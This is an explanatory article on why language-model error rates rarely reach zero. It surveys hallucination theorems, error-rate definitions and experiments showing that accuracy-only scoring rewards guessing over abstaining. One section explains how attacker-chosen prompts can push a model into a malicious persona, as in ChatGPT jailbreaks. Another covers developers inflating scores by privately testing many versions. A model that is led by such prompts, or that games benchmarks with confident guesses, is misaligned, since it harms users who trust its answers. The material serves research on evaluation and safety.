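# Residual error rates of large language models after benchmark-driven improvement, and how to report them

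## What a residual error rate is and how benchmarks shape training

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Coding assistants, many search tools, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Some of their output is wrong or harmful. To measure how often this happens, developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. They also use the scores to decide what to change in the next version. This process, called benchmark-driven improvement, has greatly reduced measured error rates. The residual error rate is the share of outputs still wrong or harmful after such improvement, for a stated set of inputs and a stated unit of counting.

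Whether that share can reach zero depends on what "error", "rate" and "zero" mean. It also depends on how developers use benchmarks to improve their models, because a score that a developer has spent months raising is weaker evidence than the same score on a test the developer has never run.

### How developers build a language model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, divides model development into stages that often overlap. Developers first collect text, much of it from the internet, and clean it by deleting duplicates, filtering out some harmful material and adjusting how much comes from each kind of source. They then pretrain the model, which contains millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a passage of this text, and an algorithm adjusts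 the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. After weeks or months of this, over trillions of tokens for the larger models, the developer has a base model that has learned grammar and a broad range of information. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the language as a whole from them.

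A base model continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want, such as a question followed by a good answer. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

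People usually use a system built around one or more models, with a chat interface, web access and filters that block some harmful inputs and outputs. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that uses models such as GPT-5. The system's error rate may differ from the bare model's, because a filter can stop a harmful answer and a web search can supply a missing fact (or a false one). Developers also keep updating systems after release, so a measured rate applies to the version tested.

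### Where benchmark scores enter

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that developers in effect optimize evaluation scores throughout development, including when they select data and algorithms, and use evaluations to help decide which models to deploy. Most leading developers keep the details private, but the Olmo 3 family is a good example to study because the Allen Institute for AI published the training data, code and intermediate versions along with the finished models. Olmo 3 reflects one team's practice, and other teams' will differ.

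The first decision is what text to train on. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) had about nine trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other material, and had to choose the proportions. They trained many tiny models, each on a different mixture, and measured how well each one predicted the correct answers to a set of benchmark tasks. They then fitted a formula for each task that predicts performance from the mixture, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted average. When they swapped in benchmarks that emphasized coding or mathematics, the same procedure returned a mixture that favoured those abilities. So a benchmark can shape a model even if none of its questions appear in the training text. A better average can also include losses on individual tasks. In one trial, the chosen mixture of web text improved the average but made performance somewhat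 worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

Later in training, the team targeted particular tests more directly. For each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, it generated 100 similar problems, with the stated purpose of raising performance on that benchmark.

Benchmarks also shape training through rewards. For mathematics, Ettinger and colleagues used a program that compares the model's answer with a reference answer and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For open-ended chat, a second language model gives a score between 0 and 1. Under the mathematics rule, "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise the score but never lower it. The same is true of benchmarks that count only correct answers. Scoring by a language model creates a different problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes models that learn to produce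 long, confident-sounding answers that score well but are factually wrong.

Training also produces many candidate versions of a model, either saved at different moments (checkpoints) or trained with different settings. For one stage of Olmo 3, the team tried four values of a setting that controls how fast the weights change, compared the resulting models on its benchmark suite, asked them informal questions, and merged two of them.

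Testing several versions of a model and reporting only the highest score can inflate that score. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) identified an undisclosed policy that let a few companies test many versions in private and release only the best performer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) cites 27 private versions of Meta's Llama 4 and gives a formula for the expected gain, which is the standard deviation of the noise in the score times the expected maximum of as many random draws as there are versions. With 27 equally good versions and bell-shaped noise, selection alone raises the winner's score by about two standard deviations on average.

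The last step is the decision to release. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes a small Tamil-first model whose developers set a rule in advance for choosing which version to release. Its translation scores had to stay close to those of an earlier version, its score for using software tools could not fall, and it had to pass every test item about its own identity and about crises. No version met the rule, so the developers waived one identity item. The released model still fails that item, a residual error that the developers knew about and documented.

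As defences, Ettinger and colleagues removed training passages that overlapped with test questions and set aside four benchmarks that they did not run on the model before release. Removing overlaps deals only with copied text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses the term adaptive overfitting for the subtler case, in which developers test and adjust so many times that the model comes to fit the benchmark even without copied text.

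### What counts as an error

An incorrect output contradicts the facts or fails the task, such as a wrong sum, a program that crashes, or a response that ignores an instruction. A hallucination is a narrower kind of error, a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI gives the example of a widely used chatbot that gave three different titles, all wrong, when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Some researchers use the word more broadly. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* also applies it to fluent content that is unsupported or internally inconsistent. Two researchers can therefore count correctly and still report different hallucination rates for the same answers.

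In practice, harmful output means output that a stated policy forbids because of the injury it could cause, such as working instructions for a weapon or encouragement to self-harm. Harm is distinct from falsehood. An accurate recipe for a poison is harmful, a wrong date for a medieval battle is nearly always harmless, and a wrong drug dose is both incorrect and harmful. Because the definition depends on the policy, a developer's harmful-output rate can rise when it tightens the policy, even if the model hasn't changed.

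An abstention is a response that declines to answer or admits to not knowing. Abstentions need to be counted separately, because a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would be useless despite having an error rate of zero.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues use the standard analogy of a weather forecaster. When a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A calibrated model can still be wrong often, but a user can judge how often from its stated confidence.

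All of these counts require a grader, the person or model that judges whether an output is correct or acceptable, and the grader's mistakes affect the measured error rate.

### One set of answers, several error rates

Take an invented model that answers 100 questions. It gets 60 right and 10 wrong, and it abstains on 30.

| Wrong answers as a share of | Calculation | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| all questions | 10 / 100 | 10% |
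| attempted answers | 10 / 70 | 14% |
| questions not answered correctly | 10 / 40 | 25% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. The 10% is the share of questions that get a false answer. The 14% is the share of the model's answers that are false, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they have already received. The 25% is the conditional hallucination rate, which is how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one.

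The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. Suppose a second model answers 85 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 5. Both models have an error rate of 10% across all questions. The second model's rate is lower than the first's as a share of attempted answers, at about 11%, but far higher as a share of questions not answered correctly, at 67%.

An error rate also depends on what is counted. A long answer with fifty factual claims, one of them false, has an error rate of 2% by claim and 100% by answer. The rate can also depend on how repeated attempts are counted. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put each prompt (the input that a user or tester sends) to a model six times and grouped four closely related prompts into a family. If a model answered three of the prompts in a family correctly on all six attempts and the fourth on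 five of six, it would be wrong on 1 of 24 attempts, or about 4%, but one prompt in four would have failed at least once.

Kelly and colleagues also compute pass^4, the probability that four attempts drawn from the six at a prompt are all correct. For the flawed prompt, 5 of the 15 possible draws exclude the failed attempt, so pass^4 is one third. The model answered the other three prompts correctly every time, so the probability of no errors across the whole family is also one third. The more familiar pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts succeeds, is 100% for every prompt. The same 24 answers could therefore be reported as a success rate of 100% (pass@4), 96% (the share of correct answers) or 33% (pass^4 across the family).

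An error rate also depends on which prompts the model is given. Kalai and colleagues define it as the probability of a wrong response to each prompt, weighted by that prompt's share of all prompts and summed. The rate can therefore change even if the model doesn't. For example, a hypothetical model that is wrong on 0.1% of questions about capital cities and 40% of questions about the birthdays of obscure people would have an error rate of about 0.5% if 1% of the questions were about birthdays and the rest about capitals, and about 20% if they were split evenly.

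### Three meanings of "zero errors"

A claim of zero errors could mean that a model failed no item on some benchmark, that its probability of failure in ordinary use is negligible, or that no input exists on which it fails. People conflate these claims, though they differ greatly.

A perfect benchmark score shows only that a model made no mistakes on a finite set of questions. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) distinguishes the empirical error, which is the average over the test items, from the expected error on unseen data. The empirical error estimates the expected error only under certain conditions, one of which is that the test data are independent of the model. Benchmark-driven improvement makes that condition harder to meet. Even on a fresh, representative test, a model can get a perfect score by chance. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 questions has about a 61% chance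 of answering 500 without a mistake, so an observed error rate of zero needs a confidence interval (a range of true rates compatible with the result).

Whether an error rate is negligible in ordinary use depends on the number of answers and the stakes. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts 99.9% reliability with 99.999%. The two would be hard to tell apart on a typical benchmark, but a service that gives a million answers a day would have 1,000 failures a day at 99.9% and 10 at 99.999%.

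The claim that no failing input exists is much stronger than a claim about the error rate in ordinary use, because it covers every possible input, and there are far more of those than people will ever type. An odd string of characters that makes a model give forbidden instructions might not appear in a billion ordinary conversations, but an attacker will look for it. No number of passed tests can establish the claim, because a single untested string could refute it.

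A proof that no failing input exists would imply the other two kinds of zero, a perfect benchmark score and a negligible failure rate in use, as long as the definition of failure stays the same and the grader makes no mistakes. A perfect score does not imply a negligible failure rate in use, and a negligible rate does not rule out failing inputs. A proof that some failing input must exist does not determine the failure rate in ordinary use, which could still be one in ten or one in a trillion.

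Several kinds of evidence bear on whether benchmark-driven improvement can bring incorrect and harmful outputs to zero. Mathematical proofs can show that failing inputs must exist or, under stated assumptions, that errors cannot fall below some rate. Experiments on training and scoring show which behaviour these processes reward. Repeated benchmark and safety tests measure failures on inputs that researchers chose. Observation of systems in use covers the inputs people actually send, though usually without an answer key. If some errors will remain, developers also have to decide what to report. Studies of what users expect from these systems, and of whether a warning changes what users do, can inform that decision.

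## What mathematical proofs say about reaching zero errors

Researchers have proved several different theorems about errors that language models cannot avoid, though news articles often treat them as a single proof that hallucination is inevitable. Some theorems set a minimum rate at which a certain kind of model gives false answers. Others show only that some inputs make a model fail, without establishing whether anyone would ever enter one.

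### A floor for pretrained models

The most informative lower bound on the error rate comes from Kalai and colleagues, who relate writing correct text to the easier task of judging whether a given text is correct. They divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E, with |V| and |E| denoting the number of texts in each. A pretrained model gives every text a probability, and its error rate is the total probability it gives to E. They assume the training data contain no errors, which favors the model.

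They then set up a yes-or-no test of whether a text is valid. Half of the test items are valid texts drawn from the training distribution (the source of the training examples). The other half are errors, each equally likely. Any language model can serve as the classifier without further training. A text counts as a "yes" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as a "no" otherwise. The misclassification rate is the share of test items that this classifier gets wrong.

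Theorem 1 links the two rates:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is small whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to all the texts it puts above the threshold and those texts' total share of the training distribution.

The factor of 2 comes from the proof, which treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. One kind is accepting a text that is actually an error. Each such text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because the errors share half of the test equally. The classifier accepts a text only if the model generates it with a probability above 1/|E|, so each accepted error adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the classifier's misclassification rate.

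Now suppose the classifier rejects some valid texts, which make up a share q of the training distribution and so q/2 of the test. A calibrated model puts a total probability within δ of q on texts below the threshold. Only a small part of this, at most |V|/|E|, can be on valid texts, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least q − δ − |V|/|E|, must be on errors. This is again twice the contribution to the misclassification rate, minus the two corrections.

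The lower bound in Theorem 1 can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose a person's birthday is missing from the training sample, and a model that always names a date gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the correct one. Because the correct date makes up half the test, the misclassification rate is 50%. δ is zero because no date lies above the threshold. Theorem 1 therefore gives a minimum error rate of 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

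The theorem holds for any model, but it is only useful when δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes it small. If a model gave the above-threshold texts too much probability overall, scaling those probabilities down by a common factor would improve its predictions, which training rewards. δ equals the slope of the training loss with respect to that scaling factor, so it is zero when training reaches a minimum. This is a weak form of calibration, since a model that has learned nothing and gives every text the same probability also has a δ of zero.

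### Facts that appear only once

Theorem 1 doesn't specify how large the misclassification rate is. Theorem 3 addresses this for arbitrary facts, which no pattern helps to predict, using the training data. It assumes that each question has one right answer, chosen at random from a fixed list and independently of the other questions. "I don't know" also counts as a valid response. The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by N, the number of training examples.

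Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much is missing from it. If we remove one training example at random, the chance that its fact appears nowhere else in the data is exactly the singleton rate (leaving abstentions aside). The rate is therefore a good estimate of how often the next question will concern a fact the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. On such questions the model's output cannot depend on the right answer, so the proof by Kalai and colleagues treats that answer as if it were drawn after training. Whichever dates the classifier accepts, it then gets half of the test wrong on average, and the factor of 2 doubles that error rate from one half to one.

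With a probability of at least 99%, any training method that produces a model from N examples satisfies

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The numerator of 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the right answer and an abstention. The term with the square root covers bad luck in sampling.

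Kalai and colleagues give the example of a 20% singleton rate, and conclude that pretrained models should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. That is a rounded version. With the correction terms included and δ set to zero, the guaranteed floor depends on the amount of data:

| Training examples (N) | Guaranteed floor | Rate a calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% or less |
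| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% or less |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% or less |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% or less |

The last column comes from the second half of the theorem, which describes a calibrated method that nearly meets the bound. The method memorizes every answer in the training data. On unseen questions it abstains as often as the training distribution does, and otherwise it guesses evenly among the possible answers. With enough data, the singleton rate is almost exactly the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach on facts of this kind.

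The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. If eight of ten training examples give Einstein's birthday and the other two give the birthdays of two obscure people, the rate is 20%, even though two of the three people appear only once. The floor also depends on users asking questions with the same frequencies as the training data. Someone who asks only about obscure people would see an error rate far above the theorem's 20%.

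### How a model can get below the floor

The floor drops to about zero for facts that the data repeat. Country capitals appear often, so their singleton rate is about zero, and models rarely get them wrong. But a floor of zero does not guarantee accuracy. The singleton rate for references should also be low, because authors and publishers mention their publications in many places, yet made-up references have been a notorious problem. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

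The same method gives a minimum rate of errors of that type for particular families of models. One example is the trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot tell whether to continue with "her mind" or "his mind", and it must be wrong at least half the time across the two prompts. A better design removes some errors that look built-in. A model that looks further back can tell the two prompts apart. Similarly, when OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it wrongly answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably.

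The larger exception is abstention, since a model that answers "I don't know" to everything makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a model is badly miscalibrated. In the single-birthday case, it would put all its probability on a response that the training distribution never gives, so δ would equal 1 and the floor on the error rate would fall below zero. OpenAI's 2025 preprint of the same work gives a more useful example, a program with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which answers what it can and otherwise abstains. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

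OpenAI also says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions have no available answer. The two positions are compatible, because a model can avoid false answers by leaving questions unanswered. The theorem doesn't determine how many it would have to leave unanswered.

Post-training moves models away from calibration. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. This removes the guarantee of errors, but it is not evidence that the errors have gone, because a model can lose calibration by becoming overconfident as well as by becoming more cautious, and only the added caution helps.

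*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) linked one-off facts to hallucination before the Nature paper did. It considered "factoids", such as who ate a tuna sandwich at which restaurant last Tuesday. It proved that a calibrated model generates false factoids at a rate close to the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, as long as false factoids far outnumber true ones and no unseen factoid is much more likely than the rest. If half of these facts appear once, about half of the factoids the model generates should be false. The later theorem adds prompts and the option to abstain.

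In "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate", Kalai and Vempala warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable, since post-training can reduce it while worsening calibration. Much of the later debate overlooks their point that any model that gives every string of text some positive probability, as language models commonly do, will hallucinate with some positive probability. That probability could be too small to matter, so they set out to bound the rate.

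*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) studies how banning errors limits what a learner can do, in a more abstract setting that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced. In their setting, a learner sees strings from an unknown language, one of a known collection, and must eventually produce only new strings that belong to it. The 2026 paper allows mistakes to continue forever but limits their rate. It proves a strict hierarchy, in which the learner cannot succeed on some collections at one permitted error rate but can at a higher one. The result concerns formal languages and limits of infinite sequences, so it doesn't provide an error rate for a chatbot, but it fits the same pattern, in which a learner that may make some errors can succeed on more collections.

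### A proof that failing inputs always exist

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, ask whether any training procedure can produce a model that is right on every input, whatever the truth is. They treat a language model as a computable function, a program that takes a string and always returns a string. They treat the truth as another function, which assigns exactly one correct output to each input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for at least one input.

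Their proof uses diagonalization, the technique with which Georg Cantor showed that there are more real numbers than whole numbers. List all the models in some family, at every stage of training, and list all possible questions. Then define the correct answers so that every model fails. The start of such a list might look like this:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 answers | A | B | A |
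| Model 1 answers | C | A | B |
| Model 2 answers | B | C | C |
| Correct answer (by definition) | anything but A | anything but A or B | anything but A, B or C |

The correct answer to question n differs from the answers of models 0 to n. Each model is therefore wrong on every question from its own number onwards, which means model 0 is wrong on every question and every model in the list is wrong on infinitely many. The argument holds for any model size, design or training data, and for a list of just one model.

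The proof is valid, but its application to real models is questionable. It constructs the truth from the models' own answers and shows that for every model there is some possible truth on which the model fails. That may not be the truth people care about. Real facts, such as a person's birthday, don't change in response to a model's guess. Xu and colleagues argue that their formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination must be inevitable there too. But a failure in one specially constructed world does not imply a failure on actual questions about chemistry or tax law.

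They do give concrete examples of problems that defeat real models. One is to list every string of length n that uses only two letters. There are 2^n of these, so a model whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input must fail once n is large enough. At n = 50, the list has more than a quadrillion entries. Other examples come from logic, including a problem that no program can solve in all cases.

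Because the definition of hallucination allows only one correct output for each input, a model that replied "that list is too long to write out" would count as hallucinating, though most people would call that reply honest and correct. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but they argue that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth makes that answer wrong. They also say their main theorem does not cover models with outside help, such as databases and programmed guardrails.

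The diagonal argument shows that a model fails on infinitely many inputs, but those inputs can still be a vanishingly small part of what people ask. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional", which does not follow.

### Infinitely many errors with almost no probability

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, prove a formal version of this objection. They first strengthen the negative result by showing that there is a single assignment of acceptable answers on which every deterministic computable model fails for infinitely many inputs. A model with a fixed database attached is also a computable program, so the result would apply to it too. They then show that the probability of receiving an input on which the model fails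 can nevertheless be made as small as one likes.

In their illustration, a whole number is drawn at random, with probability 1/2 for 0, 1/4 for 1, 1/8 for 2, and so on. (The paper misprints these probabilities; as printed, they add up to 2.) There are infinitely many numbers from m upwards, but the probability of drawing one of them is (1/2)^m, which is less than one in a million for m = 20. A model that fails on exactly the numbers from 20 upwards therefore fails on infinitely many inputs, but almost never in practice.

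The positive theorem promises an error probability below any chosen level, with high confidence, whatever the acceptable answers are and however users choose their questions. It depends on strong assumptions about the training data:

- The training questions are independent draws from the same distribution as the questions users will ask.
- Every answer in the training data is acceptable. (The authors think it would be enough for the most frequent answer to be acceptable.)
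- There is enough data. To know in advance how much is enough, a developer also needs some guarantee about how rare long questions are.

The proof uses only memorization. Its program, Rote Memorizer, stores every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty string for anything else. With enough data, the stored questions include nearly every question that is likely to come up.

The formula of Suzuki and colleagues requires about 10^34 training examples to guarantee an error rate below 1% with 99% confidence, assuming a 27-symbol alphabet and that slightly more than 99.5% of questions are at most 20 characters long. For comparison, the Olmo 3 team's pool held roughly 10^13 tokens. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about language, every method needs exponentially more data as questions get longer.

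They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't provide a method for reaching negligible error rates. They use it to rebut the inference that the diagonal argument explains why a deployed model hallucinates often. They are right that the cause is instead the model's data, training or limited computing power. But the theorem isn't evidence that real models are on course for negligible error rates.

Their result is also compatible with the floor from one-off facts, although they set Kalai and Vempala's theorem aside as a case in which the training data and the real world follow different distributions. This description isn't quite accurate, because Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the true distribution and the errors come from the sample being finite. If the distribution of questions stays fixed and the data keep growing, fewer questions remain unseen and the floor falls towards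 zero. It may fall slowly, since Kalai and Vempala note that in many datasets a constant fraction of the entities appears exactly once even as the dataset grows.

### A theorem about confidence

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, instead treats the inside of the model as an auction in which components, each with partial knowledge, compete to shape the answer. Ideally, the components would report what they know truthfully, every relevant component would take part, the combined answer would be the best that the available knowledge allows, and it would carry no more confidence than the components supplied. The theorem states that these four properties cannot all hold when a question makes the components compete over a fact they share. It adapts the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, which concerns rules for combining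 the private information of self-interested people.

A second version treats the components as forecasters. Suppose one gives a word a 90% probability of coming next, another gives it 50%, and the word occurs. Their average forecast of 70% has a penalty of 0.36 on the usual logarithmic scale, which is lower than the 0.40 average of their separate penalties. A gap like this appears whenever forecasters give different probabilities to the word that occurs. Karpowicz interprets the gap as confidence that the components did not supply.

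Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, which differs from the ordinary meaning, and notes that an overconfident answer can be correct. In the version of the theorem for transformers, the standard design for language models, the size of the gap depends on how the analyst divides the model into components, although the division does not change the model's output. The share of false answers a user receives cannot depend on that choice, so the theorem cannot set a minimum for that share.

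Karpowicz's own example shows the mismatch. Asked about the outcome of trade talks on which it has only partial information, a model could reply that the two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but that it doesn't know the result. Karpowicz counts this as a compromise because a user may find it less satisfying than a made-up outcome. But the reply contains no false statement, so anyone counting errors would consider it a success. Karpowicz also writes that the results do not prove that every model or every query must fail, which is a much weaker claim than the paper's title.

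The more practical part of the paper distinguishes whether a claim is true, which depends on the world outside the model, from whether a given body of evidence supports it. Under certain conditions, a program can check that support using only the claim and the evidence. A system that enforces this check could still pass on a false claim if the evidence is wrong.

### Harmful outputs and hostile prompts

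These theorems all concern incorrect answers. The closest counterpart for harmful answers is in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2023). It proves, within a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, that if a model retains any non-zero probability of a behaviour, there are prompts that bring it out. Longer prompts can make the behaviour more likely. So if alignment (training a model to be useful and harmless) makes a harmful behaviour rare without removing it, someone can still choose prompts that trigger it.

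Suppose a model acts as a mixture of two characters, a well-behaved one and a malicious one with a weight of one in a million. An attacker writes sentences that are each twice as likely to occur in the malicious character's conversations as in the well-behaved one's. Each sentence doubles the odds that the model continues in the malicious character. After 20 sentences, the odds have grown by a factor of about a million, and the two characters are roughly equally likely.

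In this calculation, the attack works only if some trace of the behaviour remains, some text distinguishes the malicious character from the good one, and the model treats the user's text as evidence about which character it is playing. If training could make the model ignore such evidence, the odds would not change. Wolf and colleagues regard the "jailbreaks" of ChatGPT as a large-scale demonstration of their theorem, because users got the model to drop its restrictions by leading it into a malicious persona. The jailbreaks show that the mechanism can operate in a real system, but not that an attacker can elicit every behaviour of which a trace remains.

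The condition that some probability of error remains is easy to meet because, as Kalai and Vempala observe, models commonly give every string a positive probability. A filter that checks outputs can remove the remaining probability of error for the system as a whole, but only if it never misses an error. A model that refuses every request also avoids the condition, but it is as unhelpful as one that always answers "I don't know".

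The reply by Suzuki and colleagues is much weaker for deliberate attacks. They make errors negligible by making the failing inputs improbable under the distribution of ordinary questions. An attacker doesn't draw prompts from that distribution, and one success may be enough to obtain the forbidden instructions and pass them on.

### Which kind of zero each theorem addresses

The theorems relate as follows to the three meanings of "zero errors" (a perfect benchmark score, a negligible failure rate in ordinary use, and no failing input at all).

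| Result | Kind of zero | Main condition or exception |
|---|---|---|
| Kalai and colleagues | Rules out a negligible failure rate on one-off facts, when these are common | The model is calibrated; abstaining avoids the floor |
| Xu and colleagues | Rules out the absence of failing inputs | The proof chooses the truth to defeat the model |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Allows a negligible failure rate in principle | Acceptable, representative training data in vast quantities |
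| Karpowicz | None of the three | A violation need not involve a false statement |
| Wolf and colleagues | Rules out the absence of failing inputs, for harmful behaviour | The behaviour keeps some probability after alignment |

None of these proofs rules out a perfect benchmark score. A benchmark has finitely many questions, and a program that memorizes the answer key will get them all right. The trigram example comes closest to an exception, because no trigram model can pass even a two-question test about "her mind" and "his mind", but that limit applies to an obsolete design.

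The proofs are least informative about the models that matter most to users, which are post-trained assistants that answer ordinary questions and sometimes abstain. Such a model need not be calibrated, so the lower bound on errors from facts that appear only once in training may not apply to it. Its training data also fall far short of what the positive theorem requires. These results are therefore consistent with either a high or a low failure rate in ordinary use.

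## Experiments on training and scoring models by benchmark

A post-trained assistant can avoid false answers by abstaining, and experiments show how much its training and scoring encourage this. In one experiment, researchers halved the share of wrong answers by giving "I don't know" a better reward than a wrong answer. Other experiments test whether benchmark gains hold up on new questions. Some gains do, but several recent models scored much worse when researchers changed the tasks or discounted questions that had leaked into the training data.

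### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

On a benchmark that counts only right answers, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. OpenAI gives the example of guessing an unknown birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions, guessing would earn about 3 points and produce about 997 false statements.

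Kalai and colleagues prove that if each response gets full credit or none and abstentions never get credit, guessing has an expected score at least as high as abstaining, whatever probability the model assigns to each answer. Of the ten influential benchmarks they examined, only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Its ten-point scale can still favour guessing, because a response that doesn't help the user earns 3 or 4 points, while a fair response with some factual errors earns 5 or 6.

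A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, guessing earns on average

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero only if p(1 + L) is greater than L, so a model should answer only when

p > L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 point, 75% for 3 points and 90% for 9 points. For the birthday guess, abstaining is better if the penalty is more than 1/364 of a point. A benchmark can create the same incentive as a penalty of L points without deducting any, by giving L/(1 + L) points for each abstention. If abstaining earns 0.75 points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

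With any finite penalty for wrong answers, the highest-scoring policy still produces some errors. Even when the penalty is 9 points, a model should answer a question if it has a 95% chance of being right, and one in twenty such answers will be wrong.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI published these results for two of its smaller models in 2025. The last column is calculated from the others.

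| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions if a wrong answer costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini but gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of one point, a program that always abstained would outscore both models. The conditional hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly, is 99% for o4-mini and 33% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

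The two models differ in more than their willingness to guess, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of guessing. Kalai and colleagues came closer in a rerun by giving the same model different instructions. With the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on 63.2%. When also told that only correct answers earn credit and that it should make its best guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong, and abstained on 1.5%.

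With the instruction, GPT-5-mini attempted about 62 more questions in every 100, which added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones. Its accuracy rose above o4-mini's, which hardly changed (20.6% on the plain questions and 20.2% with the instruction). GPT-5-mini was therefore less accurate on the plain questions because it abstained more often, not because it could answer fewer of them correctly.

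### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalties that appear only in the scoring cannot affect how a model answers during the test. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose open rubrics, in which the question states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored. They tested whether an open rubric would make developers more likely to adopt a method that reduces hallucination.

The method was a consistency check in which a model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The researchers ran all the SimpleQA questions with and without this check on Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each cell below gives the average score without the check and then with it.

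| Model | Accuracy, no rubric stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Penalty of 1, no rubric stated | Penalty of 1, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

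Without a stated rubric, the check removed many errors but also lowered the accuracy of all four models, so a developer who compared only accuracy scores would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table implies that Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers fell from about 28% to 9%. Its right answers fell by 10 percentage points. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% to 14%, and its right answers fell by 7 points.

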